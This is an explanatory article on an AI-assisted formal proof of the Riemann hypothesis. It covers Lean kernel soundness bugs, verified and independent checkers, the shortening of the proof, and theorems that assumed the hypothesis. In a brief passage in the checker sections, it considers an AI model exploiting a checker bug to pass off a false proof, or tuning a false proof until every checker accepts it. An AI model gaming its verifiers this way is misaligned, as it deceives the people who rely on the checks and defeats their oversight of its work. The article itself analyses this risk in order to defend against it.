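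The certificate reports one check as finished before the public log does. The communities wrote on 21 November that Lean's official kernel was among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier and *Гипотеза Римана* both report that this run was still going on 22 November. By then, the official kernel had accepted all 175,187 files in a different test, which replays them one at a time from Lean's own compiled format. The discrepancy hardly weakens the case for the theorem, because four other checkers had already accepted the full export. The official comparison run ends with the same slow step, which explains why Buzzard, according to Maier, was still waiting for it. On 26 November, Rubinstein recorded that a much shorter proof of the same five theorems had passed a comparison run in five hours, and that Lean's kernel and all the independent checkers had accepted it.

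### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026 an example had shown that Lean and an independent checker can both be wrong about the same proof. It concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

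On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a formal disproof, made with the help of AI and containing no `sorry`. Lean and nanoda both accepted it, but the disproof was invalid and relied on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Any statement follows from `False`, so the bug could have been used to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report, according to their later account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

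The fault was in how the kernel checked one complicated kind of definition. According to the release notes for the corrected version (Lean, 2026), nanoda did not have this bug. It had an unrelated one that its developer had only just fixed, and Kumar's file exploited both bugs. Someone who followed the usual advice to run an independent checker, but had not updated it that week, would have seen two programs accept a false result.

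The developers corrected other kernel bugs that summer. Later Lean release notes describe some that remained dangerous even when people checked the exported proof with `comparator`, unless they also ran an independent checker such as nanoda. Machine Logic points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, one of the best established.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean and wrote `con-leche`, explains why these bugs suddenly mattered more. For years, people had found very few soundness bugs, and running several checkers seemed to be enough protection. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs. As they also began to write enormous proofs, people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug when it could not find a real proof. Breitner has not seen a model try this unless someone told it to, and he dismisses the apparent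 examples as publicity stunts. Still, people would have little chance of noticing such an exploit in a proof that nobody can read.

### A checker with its own proof

Breitner argues that the real remedy is a verified checker, a program formally proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. Testing can only show that a checker handles the examples people have tried, while a soundness proof covers every possible input, including proofs written to exploit a bug in the checker.

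One way to prove such a thing is to translate Lean's logic into set theory. Each type in Lean becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. If a checker accepts that e has type t, then the set-theoretic meaning of e must belong to the meaning of t:

[e] ∈ [t]

If the checker replaces an expression e with a simpler expression e′, the two must have the same meaning, [e] = [e′]. Each statement becomes a set whose members are its proofs. `False` has no proofs, so it becomes the empty set. A checker that obeys these rules can't accept a proof of `False`, because the empty set would then have a member.

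Breitner first tried to apply this idea to one proof at a time. On 30 July, he asked Claude for a modified version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Like the Pythagorean triples proof, this design recorded every step, whereas a verified checker is closer to Gonthier's reducibility test.

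Both `con-leche` and `con-ron` are verified in this sense, relative to set theory. This addresses both programming mistakes like the one in July and the worry that Lean's logic is itself inconsistent. More ordinary checkers could not address that worry, because they all implement the same logic. Lean4lean's guarantee was less complete. Mario Carneiro has worked for years on proving Lean4lean sound, but the theoretical part was still unfinished in the summer. Breitner wrote on 3 December that an AI was rumoured to have completed it, but that nobody had yet published the result.

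"Relative to set theory" means that the guarantee holds only if set theory is consistent. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so accepting `con-leche`'s verdict adds little to what they assume. But they also have to trust the program that checked the soundness proof, the compiler that turned `con-leche` into machine code and the computer that ran it.

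### Faults that several checkers share

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* states that Alpöge's proof can be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is nearly right, though the formal statement being proved could also be wrong. Bugs in every checker at once sound extremely unlikely, but how unlikely they are depends on whether the checkers could fail for a common reason.

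Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that each checker has a 1% chance of accepting a particular invalid proof through a bug of its own. If these chances are independent, two checkers will both accept it once in 10,000 times, and five will do so once in 10 billion. Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a common fault that would mislead every checker. With k checkers, the chance that all of them accept the proof is

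0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ᵏ

The risk is about 1.1% with one checker, 0.11% with two, and 0.10% with five. It stays at 0.10% even with 36, the number of checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, where developers submit and compare them. With two or more checkers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from a fault common to all of them.

One possible source of such faults is the exported file that all the checkers read, since an error in the program that writes it could affect them all. The checkers' developers also work from the same account of Lean's logic. Where that account is unclear, a developer who copies what the official kernel does may copy a mistake. The Hindustan Times describes writing kernels in different programming languages as a protection, but this helps against individual programmers' slips, not against a misunderstanding they all share. Slides from June by Lean (2026) argue for having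 many kernels because disagreement between them exposes bugs. A fault common to all the kernels would go undetected because they would still agree.

The verified checker `con-leche` added much more to the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis than another ordinary checker would have, because it reduces the risk that checkers share. People trust `con-leche` because of a proof about sets, whereas much of their confidence in an ordinary checker comes from its agreement with Lean's kernel.

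The checkers' failures also can't be assumed independent if someone is deliberately looking for weaknesses. Most of the checkers are public, so a person or an AI system can test a false proof against each of them and revise it until they all accept it. Kumar's file needed two unrelated bugs, which an honest mistake would hardly ever trigger together. Nothing suggests that Claude did anything similar. A system that had found a way to prove `False` would not have needed 17 million lines, since Gopinathan's version was short. It could still have used a bug to prove one difficult lemma and proved everything else honestly, but that lemma would have had to get past the verified checkers.

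### Ninety-eight per cent or approximately certain

James Maynard of Oxford said on the day of the announcement that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was correct. Sutherland later told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", as Maier reports. Maynard gave his figure while others were still checking the code, whereas Sutherland had seen the results of most of the checks. Maynard's remaining 1 or 2 percent therefore had to include the possibility that the code would not compile or that it proved something else. According to Off the Kuff, he warned that people have to make sure a Lean check "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

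Both figures are estimates, because people have applied these tests to too few proofs of this kind to know how often a false theorem would pass them all. But Sutherland's judgement seems reasonable. The proof could now be invalid only if programs that work in different ways had all missed an error, and two of those programs have been proved sound. The hypothesis itself is even less likely to be false, because an invalid proof can still have a true conclusion, and people had already tested the first 10 trillion zeros without finding an exception.

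A different proof would be the most independent confirmation. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, said that it takes a completely different approach and seems credible, with no major gaps. Masullo considers the draft unfit for submission. If specialists confirm it, the Riemann hypothesis will have a proof that does not depend on Lean, Mathlib or the exported file, so the theorem will stand even if the checkers share a fault.

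The Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognised either proof. To win the prize, Alpöge's proof still needs suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη έλυσε μαθηματικό πρόβλημα*. A code archive on a personal website probably does not count as suitable publication, and no journal would print 250,000 pages. Alpöge plans to write the proof up properly and expects it to become much simpler. Even if a journal published his account immediately, the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028.

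## Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to people

Alpöge can explain how the search for his proof began better than the proof itself. He chose the approach and steered the work toward a setting that resembled a simpler problem he already understood. Claude then supplied many of the key steps. The proof uses higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions on groups of larger matrices. IBTimes UK reports that Alpöge acknowledged his limited mastery of them.

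The prose draft of more than 250,000 pages may have been a joke. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said so on X on 23 November and apologised for the reactions. His footnote, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, can be read either way: "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." Most reports took the figure literally. Either way, it is a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof contains.

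### Stepanov's polynomials

Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of one Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements. The simplest ones consist of the remainders on division by a prime p. For example, the field for p = 13 contains the numbers 0 to 12, and in it 5 + 9 = 1.

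The points of the curve y² = x³ − x modulo an odd prime p are the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the equation modulo p. Each x gives two points if x³ − x is a nonzero square, one if it is zero, and none otherwise. About half of the nonzero numbers are squares, so one would expect roughly p points. For p = 13 there are only 7, namely (0, 0), (1, 0), (12, 0), (5, 4), (5, 9), (8, 6) and (8, 7). The curve has its own zeta function, and the Riemann hypothesis for that function is equivalent to the claim that the number of points differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 13 the limit is about 7.2 and the actual difference is 6.

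Stepanov's method rests on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, even if one counts a zero m times when the polynomial vanishes there to order m. For example, (x − 2)³(x − 5) has degree 4, and it vanishes to order 3 at 2 and to order 1 at 5. The order is also called the multiplicity. Suppose that x³ − x is a nonzero square for N values of x, and that someone constructs a nonzero polynomial that vanishes to order m at all of them. Then

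mN ≤ D, and so N ≤ D/m

By taking m close to √p, Stepanov could reduce D/m to p/2 plus a constant times √p. Each of the N values gives two points, so the number of points on the curve is at most p plus a constant times √p. A similar argument for the values that are not squares gives a lower bound, and a further standard step reduces the constant to 2.

To make a polynomial vanish to order m at a point, mathematicians set it and its first m − 1 derivatives to zero there. Whole numbers have no useful derivative, so Alpöge needed a substitute for this step. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he compares finding multiplicity over the integers to "differentiating whole numbers".

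### A chain of theta lifts

The original Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to a given X. For X = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.83. The equivalent claim is that the sum differs from X by at most √X, apart from logarithmic factors.

Alpöge's substitute for multiplicity is a long chain of theta lifts. A theta function is an infinite series such as the sum of e^(−πn²t) over all whole numbers n. More elaborate theta functions θ(g, h) depend on an element g of one group of matrices and an element h of another. If f is an automorphic form on the first group, its theta lift is

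F(h) = ∫ f(g) θ(g, h) dg

which is an automorphic form on the second group. One can picture θ as a table with a row for each g and a column for each h. To find F(h), one multiplies the values of f by the entries in column h and adds up the results. According to Maier, the lifts in this proof run between unitary groups, whose matrices preserve a kind of length for vectors with complex entries.

Each lift in the chain imitates one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum of length X, which means about 100 for a length of 10,000 and 1,000 for a length of a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He may have had Stepanov's argument in mind, where the multiplicity is also about the square root of the quantity that sets the scale.

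Alpöge's note does not explain how the chain leads to a bound on the primes. Later explanations give some idea. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea as constructing objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. A small example shows how such a conflict can work. A nonzero whole number that is divisible by both 2¹⁰ and 3⁵ must be at least 248,832. In logarithms, its size A satisfies

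10 log 2 + 5 log 3 ≤ log A

The left side is a weighted sum over primes, and any upper limit on A also limits that sum. Divisibility therefore corresponds to multiplicity, and size corresponds to the polynomial's degree. The objects in Alpöge's proof are far more complicated than whole numbers, and the hard part is proving that they are both highly divisible and small.

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 15 November, when Alpöge and Claude combined several methods, and their proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis to the next day.

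### From 17 million lines to 76,000

In his note, Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. He had produced it with colleagues and Claude. It comes in a compact edition, written to be as short as possible, and a readable edition with more documentation.

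ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives line counts for all three versions. The reading times below assume that someone reads one line of code per minute and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 175,187 | 801 | about 794 |
| Lines of code | 14.7 million | 300,000 | 76,000 |
| All lines, including comments and blank lines | 17.4 million | 477,000 | 113,000 |
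| Reduction in lines of code | – | 49-fold | 193-fold |
| Reading time | 122 years | 2½ years | 8 months |

The reported 99.6% cut, or nearly 230-fold, comes from comparing all the lines of the original with only the code lines of the compact edition. Counting the same kind of line in both gives a 150- to 200-fold reduction. The reading times are rough estimates, and a line of the compact edition probably takes longer to read than a line of the readable one. But one person could now read the whole proof, which was too long in its original form to read in a lifetime.

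Deleting unused material would not have achieved this. According to ITHome, a volunteer project called rh-trim found that removing everything the final theorems did not use would save only about 8%. It also reports that the project's trimmed version never compiled. Nearly all the original code contributed to the result, but much of it in a roundabout way. The project also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof, and that the rest built the tools for it. Even that 6.6% is about a million lines, roughly ten times the length of the entire compact edition.

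Sernau said that he had expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications there, and then condensed it again. This can reveal waste that isn't visible in any single file. Suppose that one file takes 10,000 lines to prove that a quantity is below 10, and another file needs only that it is below 1,000. Each file looks reasonable by itself, but a reader who sees both can replace the long proof with an easy proof of the weaker bound. Some parts needed new mathematical arguments. For example, Sernau removed a part related to the Vandiver conjecture, an open problem about number systems built from roots of 1.

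The shortened proof passed the same kinds of checks as the original, so the theorem did not require most of the original length, which came from the way Claude first found the proof. At 76,000 lines, the shortened proof is not much longer than Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem, although it also draws on Mathlib, which is far larger.

However, Claude wrote all the new code and its documentation, and ITHome reports that Sernau's team said no mathematician had read it through. Shortening a proof can make it harder to understand, since the edition meant for readers has about four times as much code as the compact one. The identity for sums of two squares fits on one line, but a reader can't tell from it where it comes from, and the same can be true of a 76,000-line proof.

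### A guide with thirteen gaps

Rubinstein, who had checked the proof on his university's servers, began explaining it at the same time. On 21 November he posted a 164-page guide, and a day later a second version of 265 pages. He wrote the guide with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function, and he aimed for the style of classical analytic number theory, which uses estimates for sums and integrals instead of the abstract language of automorphic forms.

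The guide first deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates for Dirichlet characters and an inequality (M), which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It derives the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright. Rubinstein calls the guide a working draft and lists in it what remains to be written up.

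The written argument thus proves that if the thirteen hypotheses hold, so does the Riemann hypothesis. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, this statement alone is of little use, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true whatever it assumes. "If 7 is even, then the Riemann hypothesis holds" is equally correct. The guide is useful because its derivation shows how (M) controls the zeros.

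The Lean proof does not automatically fill the thirteen gaps either. A hypothesis in the guide could be false, or slightly stronger than what the code proves, even though the final theorem is correct. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code. Someone has to match each hypothesis with a theorem in the Lean library or prove it separately. The guide lists which of its inputs come from the code, which is a start.

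The second version also works through the simplest case, the lemniscate, in full. A lemniscate is a curve shaped like a figure eight, and the integral for its length leads to the equation y² = x³ − x. The curve defined by this equation has an unusual symmetry. If (x, y) satisfies the equation, so does (−x, iy), where i² = −1, because both sides change sign. Mathematicians say that a curve with extra symmetries like this one has complex multiplication. The worked case lets readers see every object in the argument before they meet the general version.

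According to Root.cz, by the end of November Rubinstein had also set out the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the distribution of the primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The 15 steps suggest this proof contains at least a new connection, though specialists have yet to judge how new it is.

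Two much longer explanations also appeared in November. A project called rh-lean-roadmap released 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki released 1,155. Both link the written argument to the Lean code, but AI systems wrote much of the text, and no independent person had reviewed either one completely. Their lengths are a better guide to how much there is to read than the 250,000 pages. Each is about a tenth as long as the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

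Experts had worked out an earlier AI proof much faster. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of papers that included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that for some fixed number c below 1, no zero of the zeta function has a real part above c. The Riemann hypothesis is the same claim with c = 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had already worked out that proof. One reason may be that they recognised much of it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the earlier proof combined things people had toyed with, but that Alpöge's proof seemed at first glance to use completely different ideas.

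On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the Dedekind zeta functions of two classes of number systems. These functions generalise Riemann's by replacing the whole numbers with a larger system, such as the Gaussian integers. A check published the next day found that the code compiles but assumes three results from the literature as axioms. Until somebody confirms that these axioms match the published theorems, the extension is conditional on the axioms. It is also little evidence of human understanding, unless people at Axiom worked out the adaptation themselves.

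### Releasing a proof before explaining it

Other number theorists supported Conrad's complaint that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions from the press. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof did not answer. Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, compared the method to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits but leaves the landscape barren.

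Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. On this view, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari concluded, in a blog post that the Hindustan Times quotes, "Now the work on RH can begin."

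De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Conrad and argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By their definition, an AI-generated proof that offers none of this is not a proof. The definition captures what Maynard meant when he said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. But whether to call the code a proof is partly a choice of words. Someone who accepts the definition can still accept that the checkers have established the theorem, and Duede's own work with Davey on proof checkers allows for this. The definition also makes it hard to say what would change if a specialist came to understand the compact edition next year, since the file would be the same.

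Events after the release support Calegari's main point. Within ten days, outsiders had written guides of several hundred to well over a thousand pages. They could not have started any of these if Alpöge had waited to release the proof until he understood everything in it. Mathematicians had also objected strongly when OpenAI and the five physicists withheld the Yang–Mills proof.

There is a better case that Alpöge should have waited a few days. He admitted on 24 November that his code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first. ITHome reports that more than a hundred volunteers were working on the long version when Anthropic replaced it. One developer said he had finished about 70% of his own shortened proof using a single AI agent. The original release also had no licence, while Sernau's has an open-source licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. Waiting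 five days would have spared people much of this work and given them better material to study. This criticism is weaker if Sernau's team needed the public reaction to get started, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did.

### Some theorems have no short proof

Alpöge thinks the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy" and that any difficulty comes from the way mathematicians currently approach it. Alternatively, some true theorems may have no proof a person could grasp, and the Riemann hypothesis may be one of them. Mathematical logic supports the existence of such theorems in a limited sense, but it provides no evidence about whether the Riemann hypothesis is one.

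In a system of axioms such as set theory, no formula that a program can calculate limits how long proofs need to be. However fast such a formula f(n) grows, some theorems with n symbols have no proof with f(n) or fewer symbols. If every theorem had a proof that short, a program could decide whether any given statement is provable by listing all texts up to that length and checking whether one of them is a proof. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability in general.

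As an explicit example, the technique Gödel introduced in 1931 can be used to write a statement G in the language of set theory, meaning that G has no proof in set theory with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If there were such a proof, we could verify it within set theory and so also prove that G is false, which would make set theory inconsistent. So if set theory is consistent, G is true and has no short proof. It does have a very long one, which consists of checking every text of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none of them proves G.

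But anyone who followed the last paragraph now knows why G is true. The explanation is short because it assumes that set theory is consistent, which set theory cannot prove about itself. Adding that assumption as an axiom gives G a short formal proof. Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 shows more generally that, for any function f that a program can calculate, some theorems have a proof of n lines in a stronger system but need more than f(n) lines in a weaker one. A theorem that has only hopelessly long proofs in one system can therefore have a short proof in another, and logic does not determine which axioms people may come to accept.

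The length of the shortest possible proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still unknown. The speed-up theorem shows that some theorems need very long proofs, but its standard examples were constructed for the purpose. In principle, we could find out whether a particular theorem has a formal proof of at most a million symbols by checking every text of that length. With 100 different symbols, however, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such texts, far too many to search. Finding a shorter proof shows that the longer one wasn't necessary, but nobody has a useful way to show that a famous theorem needs a long proof. Sernau's edition shortened the known proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a later edition could shorten it further.

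Length is also only a rough measure of how hard a proof is to understand. The very long proof of G is easy to understand because every part of it does the same thing. Mochizuki's 600 pages are short by comparison, but many specialists have failed to understand them.

There are precedents for both outcomes. André Weil proved the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields in the 1940s and had to rebuild much of algebraic geometry to do it. In the 1970s Enrico Bombieri used Stepanov's idea to prove the same result in a few pages, assuming standard facts about curves. That example gives some support to Alpöge's optimism, particularly because his own argument grew out of Stepanov's. But after half a century of work on the four colour theorem, the list of configurations is shorter and the proof still needs a computer. Heule and colleagues suspect that any proof for their colouring problems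 requires an enormous case analysis.

### Masullo's draft

Alessandro Masullo's draft raises a different problem, because he can explain what he is trying to do but has not finished the proof. He began it in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. The 940-page draft concerns Hecke L-functions, a wider family that includes the Dirichlet L-functions in Alpöge's theorem. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and he and Masullo had planned to work on it for another year and then have other specialists read it before any announcement.

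Alpöge's release changed that plan within hours. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on his blog and asked mathematicians to examine the argument. Conrad said that if they had stayed silent, people would have concluded that human creativity now requires AI. In the report that Off the Kuff quotes, Conrad also said Masullo had avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without crediting him.

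About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the proposed proof with the help of AI models. He gave no details and declined to comment on whether the strategy was correct. The draft is also missing a central part. Masullo derives a formula that relates the positions of the zeros to arithmetic data and sketches in the introduction how this should determine where the zeros can lie. But on page 522 he left a note to himself to state and prove the main theorems about their location.

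Conrad had called the draft credible and free of major gaps. His opinion is some evidence, because he knows the draft better than anyone except Masullo, but it is hard to reconcile with the missing proof of the main theorems. He may have meant that the sketch contains all the necessary ideas.

If Masullo's strategy works, readers will have an author who can tell them why he chose each step and what he tried before. They will also get a result for Hecke L-functions that Alpöge's five theorems do not cover. Masullo still has to address the reported problems and write the theorems he left for later. Until he does, specialists can assess his plan but have no complete proof to check.

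## Theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or the exponential time hypothesis

Mathematicians used the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it. According to Understanding AI, hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is true. Complexity theorists, who study how much time computations need, similarly relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any program must take to solve certain logical puzzles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and on 20 November Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other researchers then had to work out what these results meant for theorems they had published years before.

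### What follows from a conjecture

Someone who derives T from a conjecture C has proved the conditional theorem "if C, then T", which holds whether or not C is true. If C is later proved, T becomes a theorem too. If C is disproved, the conditional no longer gives any reason to believe T, though T may still be true.

Suppose that a reader is 95% confident in C and 99% confident that the derivation is correct. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is

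0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

and T is at least that probable. Independence hardly matters here. Even if the two never failed together, one of them would fail only 6% of the time, which still leaves 94%. A second independent conjecture at 95% lowers the minimum to about 89%, and with ten such conjectures it is about 59%.

If C is proved, the reader's minimum confidence in T rises to 99%, which is their confidence in the derivation. If C is disproved, the minimum falls to zero because this argument no longer supports T, though T may still be true. When a hundred theorems assume the same conjecture, they all keep or lose this support together. This risk is easier to manage than the risk in the classification of finite simple groups, because everyone knows which conjecture the theorems depend on, while a fatal error in the classification could be in any of several hundred papers.

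### Keeping track of the assumption

In Lean, a conditional theorem could begin like this:

```
theorem T_of_RH (h : RiemannHypothesis) : T := ...
```

The assumption `h` is part of the theorem's formal statement. Anyone who uses the theorem to prove something else must either supply a proof of the hypothesis or include the same assumption in their own statement, so the assumption cannot be lost, however long the chain of results. If a user instead declared the hypothesis as an axiom, the theorem's statement would not mention it, but `#print axioms` would still list it.

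Prose has no such safeguard. Suppose a paper proves T under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and a survey lists T in a chapter whose opening sentence mentions the hypothesis. A third paper that cites the survey for T can easily omit the condition, and its readers would have to go back two steps to find it.

News coverage can obscure the assumption a theorem depends on. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk studied edit distance, the smallest number of one-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The standard algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the square of the length. They showed that no algorithm can do substantially better unless the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false, and they put that condition in their paper's title. The Boston Globe reported in its headline that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking for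 a solution "that Doesn't Exist". In Geomblog's *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016), Indyk complains that the article discussed the condition only at the end, where readers could easily miss it.

### Miller's primality test

Even a paper that states its condition may state it too vaguely. Papers that assume "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" do not all need it for the same functions. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, for example, needs it only for Dirichlet L-functions, the family that Alpöge's theorem covers.

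An odd number n can be tested for primality by writing n − 1 as 2ˢ·d, with d odd, and choosing a base a that is not a multiple of n. The test computes the remainders when aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on, up to the power (n − 1)/2, are divided by n. If n is prime, either aᵈ leaves remainder 1 or some number in the list leaves remainder n − 1. If neither happens, n is composite. Some composite numbers pass with certain bases. For example, 2,047 = 23 × 89 passes with base 2 but not with base 3. Here n − 1 = 2 × 1,023, so d = 1,023, which is a multiple of 11. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves remainder 1, 2¹⁰²³ does too.

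If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd composite n fails the test for some base below 2(log n)². For 2,047 this means trying bases up to 116, and for a 300-digit number it means trying fewer than a million. The bound holds because every odd composite n has a Dirichlet character χ that takes some nonzero value other than 1, but has χ(a) = 1 for every base a for which n passes the test. If n passed for all the small bases, the series for the L-function of χ would begin with the same terms as the series for the zeta function. The generalised hypothesis limits how many opening terms the two series can share.

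Miller's test has therefore been unconditionally correct since November 2026. This changes little in practice, because most software tries random bases and accepts a tiny risk of error. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had already found an unconditional test in 2002 whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. But the best proven version of their method takes time about (log n)⁶, whereas Miller's takes about (log n)⁴.

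Miller's theorem also provided a way to test the generalised Riemann hypothesis, since a composite number that passed the primality test for every base below the limit would have disproved it.

### Hooley's theorem

Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem also assumes "the generalised Riemann hypothesis", but it remains conditional. It concerns a conjecture that Emil Artin made in 1927. For a prime p other than 2 or 5, the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats with a period of at most p − 1 digits. The prime 7 has this full period of six digits, but 13 has a period of six rather than twelve. Artin's conjecture implies that infinitely many primes have the full period. Assuming the hypothesis, Hooley proved this and found that about 37.4% of primes have it.

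The period of 1/p is shorter than p − 1 exactly when some prime q divides p − 1 and 10 raised to the power (p − 1)/q leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For p = 13 this happens with q = 2, since 10⁶ leaves remainder 1. To count such primes p for a given q, Hooley used the number system formed by extending the fractions with the q-th roots of 1 and a q-th root of 10. Each such system has a Dedekind zeta function, and Hooley needed the Riemann hypothesis for these functions to control the errors in the counts for many values of q at once.

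Alpöge's theorem would have been enough if Hooley had added only the roots of 1, because each zeta function would then have been a product of Dirichlet L-functions. But the root of 10 brings in factors that are not Dirichlet L-functions. Axiom's extension of Alpöge's method to some Dedekind zeta functions is itself conditional, so it would not yet make Hooley's theorem unconditional even if it covered the right number systems. Masullo's unfinished draft is about Hecke L-functions, which include the functions Hooley needs.

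Two papers can therefore both contain the phrase "assuming GRH", but the theorem in only one of them may have become unconditional on 20 November. To find out which, readers have to check which functions each proof uses.

### A theorem that followed either way

In the 1930s mathematicians proved a theorem by deriving it both from the generalised Riemann hypothesis and from its failure. It is about number systems with more than one way to factor a number. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers,

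6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

and none of these four factors breaks up further. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails. It is 2 for this system and 1 for the Gaussian integers, where factorisation is unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss had conjectured, in different language, that the class numbers of systems built from √−d grow without limit as d increases.

Erich Hecke had shown that this follows from the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. In 1934, after work by Max Deuring and Louis Mordell, Hans Heilbronn showed that it also follows if the hypothesis is false, because a single zero of a Dirichlet L-function with real part above 1/2 would force the class numbers to grow without limit. The hypothesis is either true or false, so Gauss was right. The argument holds whether or not a reader believes the hypothesis. It could also be formalised in Lean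 without adding an assumption, because the standard axiom `Classical.choice` implies that every statement is either true or false.

Mathematicians could not use the argument to calculate how large d had to be, because if the hypothesis was false, the rate of growth depended on the position of a zero nobody had found. They knew nine systems with class number 1, the last at d = 163, and could not exclude a tenth. Kurt Heegner, Alan Baker and Harold Stark excluded it by other methods in the 1950s and 1960s. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, Hecke's half of the argument is enough. It gives a computable lower bound that grows like √d / log d, far faster than the earlier computable unconditional bounds, which grow roughly like log d.

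### How the exponential time hypothesis supported other bounds

If a hypothesis is disproved, the theorems that assume it have to be sorted in a different way. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is about 3-SAT, a version of the clause-satisfying problem that Heule and colleagues gave their solver. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three entries, such as "x or y or not z". Trying every assignment for a formula with n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and by 2026 better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ.

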